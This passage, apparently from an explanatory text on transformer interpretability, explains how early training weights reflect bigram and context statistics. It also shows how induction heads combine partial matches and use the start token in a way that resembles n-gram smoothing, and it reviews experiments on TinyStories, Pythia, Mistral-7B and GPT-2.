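"Cats" and "mice" both follow "chase" and have identical columns in the table above, so their score is 0.023, the same as the score of "cats" with itself. "Cats" and "dogs" score −0.008 even though both come before "chase", because the mapping does not use what follows a token. It also gives common tokens larger scores than rare ones.

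The context mapping Φ records which tokens appear anywhere earlier in the text when i comes next:

Φ_ij = (1/T) Σ_t (1/t) Σ_{m≤t} P(token t+1 is i and token m is j) − μ_j

T is the number of predictions per sequence, which is 2 here. μ_j is the average of column j, and subtracting it makes each column add up to zero. "Mice" comes third in one of the two sequences, with "cats" as one of the two tokens before it. The entry for "mice" and "cats" is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125, minus the column average of 0.094.

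| Next token | dogs earlier | cats earlier | chase earlier | mice earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | −0.094 | −0.094 | −0.063 | 0 |
| cats | 0.031 | −0.094 | 0.063 | 0 |
| chase | 0.156 | 0.156 | −0.063 | 0 |
| mice | −0.094 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0 |

Only this mapping distinguishes "cats", which comes after "dogs", from "mice", which comes after "cats". It gives every earlier token the same weight, regardless of word order or distance, so it is closer to a list of topics than to an n-gram table.

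Im and colleagues calculated all three mappings for TinyStories. In the bigram mapping, the 30 tokens most strongly associated with "red" included "ball", "car" and "truck". The interchangeability mapping linked "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared", and the context mapping linked "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat". The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the idea, so the examples don't show how much noise the full lists contain.

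### Which weights get which statistic

The output matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, starts out as a multiple of the bigram mapping B. Each layer's value matrix, which determines what a head writes, starts out as a multiple of ΦᵀBᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns.

Suppose a head attends to "pond". Φᵀ maps "pond" to words that tend to come later, such as "fish", and Bᵀ maps "fish" to the tokens that usually come directly before it. The head writes those tokens into the residual stream. The output matrix then raises the logits of the words that usually follow them, including "fish" and other words that occur in the same places.

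The query-key matrix starts out as a multiple of a table Q that combines all three mappings:

1. Multiply S by Φ. The result scores how well an earlier token predicts a next token, or words interchangeable with it.
2. At each position in the training text, look up this score for the actual next token and every token up to that position.
3. Subtract the position's average score and divide by the number of tokens so far.
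4. Assign each result to the pair made up of the current token and the earlier token, and average over the whole text.

A head thus learns to attend to tokens that, once transformed by the value and output matrices, improve the next prediction. In "cats chase mice", when the current token is "chase", step 2 gives a score of −0.007 to "cats" and 0.006 to "chase". The other sentence gives the same scores with "dogs" in place of "cats". So at "chase", the head learns to attend to that token more than to the animal before it, which only reinforces the bigram prediction.

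After "dogs chase" the next word is always "cats", so a trigram model would predict it with certainty. A transformer whose weights consist only of these leading terms cannot, because the columns for "cats" and "mice" in B are identical and the output matrix gives both words the same score whatever the heads write. Φ contains the information needed to separate the two words, but the other matrices remove the distinction. In real text, few words have exactly the same predecessors, so the distinction would be only partly lost. Still, the example shows that weights can reflect statistics of long contexts without the transformer yet using them as an n-gram model would.

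### Output first, then value, then attention

If all the weights start at zero, the heads output zero and the model assigns every token a probability of 1/V. The first training step can change only the output matrix. The gradient for the value matrix is multiplied by the output matrix, which is still zero, and the gradient for the query-key matrix is multiplied by both the output and value matrices.

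The first step sets the output matrix to ηB, where η is the learning rate. This is the update rule that Bietti and colleagues derived for a single matrix, with 1/V as the model's current estimate. In the second step, the gradient of the value matrix is proportional to the output matrix, which has size η, so multiplying by the learning rate gives a change of size η². In the third step, the gradient of the query-key matrix is proportional to the product of the output and value matrices, which has size η³, so the change has size η⁴.

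As long as the predictions stay close to uniform, each further step pushes in nearly the same direction. After s steps, the multipliers are:

| Weights | Leading term | Multiplier | After five steps at η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | B | sη | 0.025 |
| Value matrices | ΦᵀBᵀ | s(s−1)η²/2 | 0.00025 |
| Query-key matrices | Q | about s⁴η⁴/8 for large s | 0.00000002 |

Scores for relative position grow at the same rate as the query-key matrices. Every layer has the same leading terms because the layers below it have hardly changed the residual stream at this stage.

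Five such steps barely change the predictions. In the toy corpus, they raise the probability of "chase" after "dogs" from 25 to 25.1 per cent, although "chase" always follows "dogs" there. Im and colleagues acknowledge that these features change the model's text very little, but suggest that they matter as a starting point for later learning.

A weight matrix proportional to B is also not yet a good bigram model. The best zero-layer model matches the bigram probabilities even after rare tokens. In B, each token's row is scaled by the token's frequency, so after a rare word the direct path predicts a nearly even spread over the vocabulary. Real transformers at this stage predict common words such as "the" after almost everything. The difference may come from the one-hot embeddings, which have no direction in common, so what the output matrix learns about one token does not carry over to another.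 Ordinary embeddings can share a component that raises the probability of common words after every token.

Results on a different task suggest that the order in which layers are trained can affect whether a transformer learns at all, as well as how quickly. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a transformer with one attention head to decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol. They proved that one training step on the attention weights, followed by training the output layer to the end, cannot learn the task for every choice of symbol. The same procedure succeeds if it is preceded by a step on the output layer. The attention weights receive too little information about where to attend until the output layer has begun to favour the right symbol.

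The argument from powers of the learning rate assumes plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small change. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, ignores the size of the gradient and moves every weight by η. Under sign descent, the value matrix would grow as fast as the output matrix once it had any gradient, and the delay would shrink to a step or two. The frequency scaling in B would also disappear. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) gives different scaling laws for the two methods, and these laws closely match the training of a bigram model with a 32,000-token vocabulary on web text.

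### Comparing predicted and trained weights

To test the theorem, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of the kind it describes on TinyStories, using 200-token sequences and a vocabulary limited to the 3,000 most common words. They compared each trained matrix with its predicted leading term by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the weights but not their overall size.

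At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest similarity at any point in 100 passes through the data was 0.9985 for the output matrix, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9995 for the query-key matrices. A model with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave almost the same results over ten passes.

This is far better than the theorem guarantees. With three layers and 200 tokens, the theorem covers only s ≤ 1/(36η), which is five steps at this learning rate, and the experiment ran for about 3,200. For the query-key matrices, the error that the theorem allows is larger than the predicted term itself. The theorem also assumes that the weights start at or very near zero. In this setting, that limits the standard deviation of the initial random values to about 2 × 10^−13, while 0.02 is common in practice. The evidence that the formulas describe trained weights therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

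The match is near-perfect partly because the model had learned so little. After 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the output matrix gives a word pair that makes up 1 per cent of the text a logit of about 0.16, which multiplies its odds by less than 1.2. The predictions are still so close to uniform that the gradient would have changed direction little.

A run with ten times the learning rate is a harder test because the loss fell considerably, from 8.00 to 5.35 after 100 passes. The theorem does not cover even one step at this rate, but every matrix still had a similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

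Guessing uniformly among 3,000 words gives a loss of 8.00, and a loss of 5.35 corresponds to a perplexity of about 211. The bigram model that Jurafsky and Martin describe reached a perplexity of 170 on the *Wall Street Journal*, which is much harder text than children's stories. So the transformer had probably not matched an ordinary bigram table by the end of the run. The experiment does not show what its weights would look like once it had.

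Im and colleagues also tested whether this model depended on the leading terms. They removed from one matrix at a time the part that lay in the predicted direction:

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
| Output | 8.287 |

Without the bigram term in its output matrix, the model did worse than uniform guessing. Removing the value terms also hurt its predictions a great deal, but removing the query-key terms made almost no difference. The heads' output was already useful, but their learned attention patterns were not. So although the query-key matrices showed very high similarity, they hardly affected the predictions.

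The experiment had no control that removed an equally large part of each matrix in another direction. With a similarity above 0.7, the predicted direction accounts for at least half of a matrix's squared norm, so removing it would probably do damage anyway.

### An indirect comparison in Pythia

Narrower embeddings, multiple heads and feed-forward layers prevent a direct comparison between an ordinary language model's weights and these tables. Im and colleagues therefore compared the similarities between tokens in Pythia-1.4B with those the theorem predicts.

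They gave the model one token at a time and recorded the vectors entering and leaving each layer. They used the vectors leaving a layer to calculate a covariance matrix, which shows how closely the vectors for any two tokens vary together. They calculated a second covariance matrix from the rows of ΦᵀBᵀ, after scaling the rows to equal length. Both matrices have one row and one column per token, even though the vectors behind them differ in length, so the researchers could compare them using cosine similarity. For attention, they averaged the query-key products of a layer's heads and used the vectors entering the layer to turn the average into a table of token pairs. They then compared the covariance matrix of that table with the one for Q.

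The predicted terms, calculated from 100,000 samples of web text, matched the model very closely early in training. The match held for the vectors in every layer and for attention in every layer except the first. The model later drifted away from the predicted features, starting in the lower layers, though much of the similarity lasted well beyond the early steps. A second collection of web text gave similar results.

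The first layer was also the only one where the similarity changed clearly when Im and colleagues left out the feed-forward part of each layer's output. This suggests that the first feed-forward layer gives tokens a structure like the one the theorem assigns to the value matrices. The theorem does not cover feed-forward layers, so it cannot explain this result, but the result is consistent with Chang and Bergen's finding that bigram subnetworks are concentrated in the first feed-forward layer.

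Individual heads changed at different rates. Those in layer 2 took longer to develop the predicted features than those in layers 13 and 24. The heads in layer 13 were the first to diverge from one another.

This evidence is weaker than the TinyStories result. Two models can represent the same tokens as similar but use that information differently. A covariance matrix for "cats" and "mice" does not show that any weights make "mice" more likely after "chase". When the input is a single token, an attention head can attend only to that token, so each layer's output vectors show nothing about how the model combines tokens. It would help to know whether a simpler statistic, such as how often two tokens occur near each other, matches Pythia just as well.

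### When attention starts to matter

A test on Pythia supports the idea that attention learns late. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how strongly each head attends, on average over a corpus, from one kind of token to another, and what it copies from the attended token. They then ran the model on new text and replaced every head's output with the output predicted from these averages for the tokens present. The replacement ignores the order of earlier tokens, so a model that relies on that order should predict less accurately. They made this replacement at positions where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, about 65 per cent of the text.

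For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while the loss itself fell by more than three nats. The loss added by the replacement began to rise sharply around step 128 in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

The attention patterns followed the same timetable. They hardly changed until step 128, and the heads spread their attention almost as random weights would, favoring some tokens over others by only about 1.5 to 1 on average. By the end of training, the ratio was above 20 to 1. The early learning must therefore have happened in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the matrices that determine what the heads output.

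Pythia's developers trained it with Adam, so the powers of η cannot fully explain this order. The dependence between the matrices, which Bietti and colleagues also found, may be enough to explain it. The experiment doesn't test the formulas themselves, because Adler and colleagues took their averages from the model's attention at each checkpoint, not from counts of the text.

Step 128 is well before step 1,000, around which Pythia's predictions are most similar to bigrams and trigrams, and before its induction heads form. The leading terms contain no induction circuit because they give every layer the same weights, and the two heads in that circuit need different weights.

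## How induction circuits handle rare and partial matches, 2026

Even a fully formed induction circuit has trouble with contexts that have occurred only once before, or never. If its head counts only exact matches, a single earlier occurrence makes it assign probability 1 to the token that followed, and with no earlier occurrence it has nothing to count. The problem is worse for longer contexts, which recur less often. In a random sequence of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five, the last two tokens have appeared earlier as the same pair about 1.2 times on average, and the last four have appeared earlier in the same order only about 0.04 times.

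The first Markov-chain experiments revealed little about how transformers handle rare matches, because the test sequences were long enough that raw and smoothed counts gave nearly the same estimates. Akyürek and colleagues found signs that transformers combine contexts of different lengths. *From Markov to Laplace* (Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with those of add-constant smoothing throughout a sequence of zeros and ones. A two-layer transformer matched the smoothed predictions well, though less closely than a one-layer Mamba. But these comparisons don't show how attention could produce smoothed estimates. In 2026, D'Angelo and colleagues worked out a mechanism and then looked for it in trained models.

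### Giving partial matches some of the attention

Their circuit has two attention layers and predicts the next token from the last k. To keep it readable, they gave each token a one-hot vector, left out feed-forward layers, and had each head append its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. Earlier work had proved that such models are equivalent to ordinary attention-only transformers. The circuit works as follows:

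1. The first layer has k heads. One copies the token one position back, another copies the token two positions back, and so on. Every position then holds its own token and the k tokens before it.
2. The single head in the second layer compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each candidate position, place by place. Each agreement adds β to that position's attention score.
3. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each agreement multiplies the position's weight by e^β.
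4. The head averages the tokens at those positions, using the weights. This average is the prediction.

If n_s is the number of context tokens that agree at position s, the probability of token m is:

P(m) = Σ_{s where the token is m} e^(β n_s) / Σ_s e^(β n_s)

Both sums leave out the first few positions, which don't have k tokens before them. (In this circuit the average is already a probability. An ordinary transformer would also have to convert it to logits, roughly by taking logarithms, before the final softmax.)

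Suppose k is 2, the only tokens are X and Y, and the text is "Y X Y Y Y Y Y X X X". The current context is "X X", and there are eight positions to compare it with:

| Position | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens before it | Y X | X Y | Y Y | Y Y | Y Y | Y Y | Y X | X X |
| Tokens that agree with "X X" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight when β = 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 |
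| Token at the position | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | X | X | X |

The one full match is followed by X, the three half matches by X once and Y twice, and the four non-matches by X once and Y three times. The weights for X add up to 63.0 out of 80.8, so X gets a probability of 0.78.

The value of β controls how much the partial matches count. At β = 0, every position has the same weight, so X gets a probability of 3/8, its unigram frequency over these positions. At very large β, only the full match counts and X gets a probability of 1, as in the exact counting that earlier studies of Markov chains had described.

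### A mixture of n-gram models

The same prediction can be written as a mixture of n-gram models with different context lengths. For each subset of the context tokens, the mixture counts the positions that match on at least those tokens and multiplies the count by γ = e^β − 1 once for each token in the subset. When k = 2, a full match is counted for the empty subset, both single-token subsets, and the full pair, so its total weight is 1 + 2γ + γ² = (1 + γ)² = e^(2β). A half match gets 1 + γ = e^β, and a non-match gets 1. These are the same weights that the attention head gives them.

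With β = 2, the mixture for the example is:

| Context tokens used | Probability of X | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 9.9% |
| One | 0.60 | 39.6% |
| Both | 1.00 | 50.5% |

Jelinek-Mercer interpolation also has this form, but its simplest version uses the same shares for every context, whereas the circuit's shares depend on what the text contains. If the example had no full match, the last row's share would drop to zero and the one-token row's would rise to 73.2 per cent, giving X a probability of 0.32. With five full matches instead of one, all followed by X, the last row's share would be 68.2 per cent.

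Earlier language models also used adaptive weights. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1996) describes versions of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing that group contexts by how often they occurred and fit separate weights for each group. Those versions need held-out data to fit the weights, whereas the circuit gets its weights from softmax, with β as the only setting.

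More distinctively, the circuit can match an older token even when the newer one differs. A trigram model that shortens its context always drops the oldest token first, but the circuit also counts position 4, where only the older token matches. This is one of Nguyen's wildcard rules, applied to counts from the context.

Back-off corresponds roughly to very large β. If there is no full match, the half matches get all the attention, so the head moves to a shorter context without a separate rule. Katz back-off, a widely used version from 1987, differs in two ways. With equal weights, the head attends as much to a match on the older token as to a match on the recent one, whereas Katz back-off would use only the recent token. Katz back-off also reduces the counts of continuations that have occurred, to leave some probability for those that have not, and a head with very large β doesn't do this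 when there is a full match.

### Matching more sharply in longer texts

We can also think of partial matches as adjustments to the exact counts. In the example, the exact counts are 1 for X and 0 for Y. The shorter contexts have the same effect as adding 0.54 to the count for X and 0.44 to the count for Y, since X's share of the total is then 1.54/1.98, or 0.78.

These additions favour tokens that are common after similar contexts. Add-one smoothing can't do this. Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither phrase is in the training data, add-one smoothing makes them equally likely, even though "the" is much more common than "thou". They found that additive smoothing performed poorly on newspaper text and that Katz's method and one version of Jelinek-Mercer consistently performed well. They also described MacKay and Peto's proposal to add a fixed number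 of imaginary occurrences, divided among tokens in the proportions the shorter context predicts.

The circuit's additions grow in number with the text, because a longer text contains more partial matches. With one full match and 999 non-matches, β = 2 gives the full match only 5 per cent of the attention. Even if the number of full matches grew in proportion to the text, their share would never approach 100 per cent. With a fixed β, the circuit therefore keeps mixing in other contexts however much evidence it has about the current one.

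D'Angelo and colleagues derived an approximate β that makes the additions average α per token, for chains in which the contexts are unrelated. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, it is:

β ≈ ln(1 + V / ((1 + αV^(k+1) / (T − k − 1))^(1/k) − 1))

With k = 2, V = 5 and α = 1, β should be about 1.6 for 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. Each matching token then multiplies a position's weight by 4.8, 7.7 and 85 respectively. The formula treats all contexts as equally common and occurrences as independent, which D'Angelo and colleagues call a coarse approximation. A trained transformer that reads texts of many lengths would need either a way to change β with position or a single compromise value.

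### The start token as a pseudo-count

Many language models put a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every text. In the circuit, this token has a fixed attention score, κ, and its weight is divided equally among the V tokens in the vocabulary. It therefore adds e^κ to the total weight and e^κ / V to the weight of each token.

If κ is 4 in the example, the start token has a weight of 54.6, split evenly between X and Y. The weight for X rises from 63.0 to 90.3, but the total rises from 80.8 to 135.4, so the probability of X falls from 0.78 to 0.67. A full match also has a weight of 54.6, so the start token has the same effect as adding a smoothing pseudo-count of 0.5 full matches to each of X and Y.

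D'Angelo and colleagues proved that the circuit can implement add-α smoothing exactly in the limit of very large β, if κ grows along with it:

κ = kβ + ln(αV)

With α = 0.5, only the full match and the start token would then count in the example, and X would get 1.5/2, or 0.75. The partial matches lower it further, to 0.67.

Unlike partial matches, the start token adds the same amount at every text length, so one setting works for both short and long sequences. Its weakness, which Chen and Goodman identified, is that it splits this amount evenly over the vocabulary, regardless of how common each word is.

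### Which method trained models use

To test the account, D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on chains with five tokens, in which the next token depends on the last two. They generated the chains in two ways:

- In independent chains, the probabilities after one pair of tokens have nothing to do with those after any other pair.
- In hierarchical chains, the probabilities after each pair are a random variation on those for the pair's most recent token. What follows "a b" therefore gives some information about what follows "c b". If a model knew the probabilities for "b" alone, its best estimate for "a b" would add five imaginary occurrences distributed in that way, much as MacKay and Peto proposed.

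The study compared the hand-built circuit with a trained model of the same design and with a standard two-layer transformer with learned 64-dimensional embeddings, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. Each training run lasted a million steps and used only the loss on the final token. The study measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models' predictions and the chains' true probabilities.

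On independent chains without a start token, the hand-built circuit with β = 100 did no better than raw counting, whose estimates were far from the true probabilities in short sequences. With β set by the formula, the circuit came close to the Bayes-optimal prediction, as did the trained models. With a start token, the circuit's predictions were nearly optimal even at β = 100.

On hierarchical chains, the hand-built circuit had only two adjustable numbers, one β for the most recent token and one for the older token. It did as well as the fully trained models, and all of them clearly beat add-α smoothing for every value of α tested. Add-α smoothing is a weak baseline because it ignores shorter contexts, and Jelinek-Mercer interpolation would have been a harder test.

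The attention patterns are better evidence than the predictions, because they changed with the task in the way the theory implies:

| Chains | Start token | Where the second-layer head attended |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Full and partial matches |
| Independent | Yes | Full matches and the start token |
| Hierarchical | Yes | Full and partial matches |

Partial matches help even in independent chains, where they contain no information about the current context. An average over many unrelated contexts is close to an even spread over the vocabulary, so it can serve as a pseudo-count. Once the models had a start token to use for this purpose, they stopped attending to partial matches. In hierarchical chains, where partial matches are informative, they kept attending to them even with a start token.

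The models trained on hierarchical chains gave the most recent token a larger β than the older one. If the two values were 3 and 1 in the example above, a full match would still have a weight of 54.6, but a match on the recent token alone would have a weight of 20.1 and a match on the older token alone 2.7. X would get a probability of 0.75. D'Angelo and colleagues' interpretation is that this ordering suits hierarchical chains because two contexts with the same recent token have related probabilities, while two that share only the older token generally do not. They have not proved which values of β are optimal for either kind of chain.

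The experiments are less conclusive about whether training would find the whole circuit from scratch. In at least one of the trained models, the first-layer heads started out as copying heads, although training could change them. The start token's vector was also fixed as an even mixture of all tokens, so the models could learn how much to attend to it but not what it contributed. No heads were ablated, though that matters less in a model this small.

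They did prove that if the initial weights treat all tokens alike, gradient descent in infinitely small steps keeps treating them alike, because renaming the tokens leaves these tasks unchanged. With the copying heads in place, the second layer can therefore only test whether two tokens are the same. The proof does not determine which positions in the two contexts the head compares or how strongly.

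Words in natural language are not interchangeable. Swapping "the" and "Hull" throughout a text would make it nonsense. An attention head trained on text can therefore learn to treat some different words as a match, as the fuzzy induction heads in large models do.

### Do language models trained on text do this?

The theory covers two-layer models and artificial sequences. Evidence from pretrained language models supports parts of it, particularly the idea that induction heads use more than one token of context.

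In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences from repeated chunks that contained the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so matching "c" alone doesn't determine the next token. In three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, induction heads in later layers, but not earlier ones, learned to attend to the token that had followed "c" in the same kind of chunk as the current one.

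After one previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model was ablated, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. But it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. This is causal evidence that the induction head depends on a longer context than the current token. The experiment doesn't show how the head behaves when only part of that context matches, because the right chunk had usually occurred several times already.

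Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the effect of match length on ordinary prose. He ran Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and compared each head's attention to a position with its average attention at the same distance. The table shows the ratio for positions where the preceding tokens matched the current context:

| Heads | One token matches | Two match | Three or more match |
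|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |

Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer ones. Oskin interprets this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found. The step from one token to two fits that description, multiplying attention by 2.2 on average over all heads. If a third token multiplied it by the same factor, the ratio would reach about 8.4, but he measured 4.6. Most heads may match only two tokens, or the strongest may already give the match nearly all their attention. He also counted only unbroken runs of matching tokens, so the results don't test whether heads use non-adjacent matches.

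Some of these heads use more than matching tokens. Oskin selected 16 heads that were good at choosing which earlier occurrence of the current word to copy from, and compared them with a rule that picks the occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens matching the current context. The heads and the rule chose the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads led to the right prediction and the rule did not. In roughly four-fifths of those, the occurrence the heads chose had no matching token before the shared word, but was typically from the same scene or about the same person.

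A model of in-context prediction on real text probably needs both exact n-gram matching and fuzzy matching. Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, built a predictor that combines them, using a neural network to measure similarity for the fuzzy matches.

The start token's role in language models is harder to establish. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, reports that three induction heads in GPT-2 put between 79 and 97 per cent of their attention on the start token in ordinary text. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, induction heads attended to the start token during the first copy. During the second, they put 84 to 93 per cent of their attention on the tokens that had followed the earlier matches. That left at most 16 per cent for all other tokens, so the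 start token had at most about a fifth of the weight of the match. A pseudo-count would behave this way, dominating when there is no evidence and mattering little when there is a clear match.

However, the start token in these models doesn't seem to carry an even mixture of the vocabulary. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) found that the start token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it writes very little. If the start token takes 40 per cent of the attention, as in the example above, a head that would have raised a token's logit by 5 raises it by only 3. This multiplies the token's odds by about 20 instead of 148.

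When an induction head attends mostly to the start token, the rest of the model has more influence on the prediction, including any corpus statistics stored in its weights. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on text that mostly followed a fixed bigram table. The exceptions were a few trigger characters, each followed by a copy of the character before it. The attention head was active at the triggers. Everywhere else it attended to the start token, and the feed-forward layer supplied the bigram prediction. If induction heads in language models work similarly, they attend to the start token when the context offers no good match, and the model falls back on stored predictions. That would be closer to interpolation between in-context and corpus statistics than to add-α smoothing, but none of these studies tested this directly.
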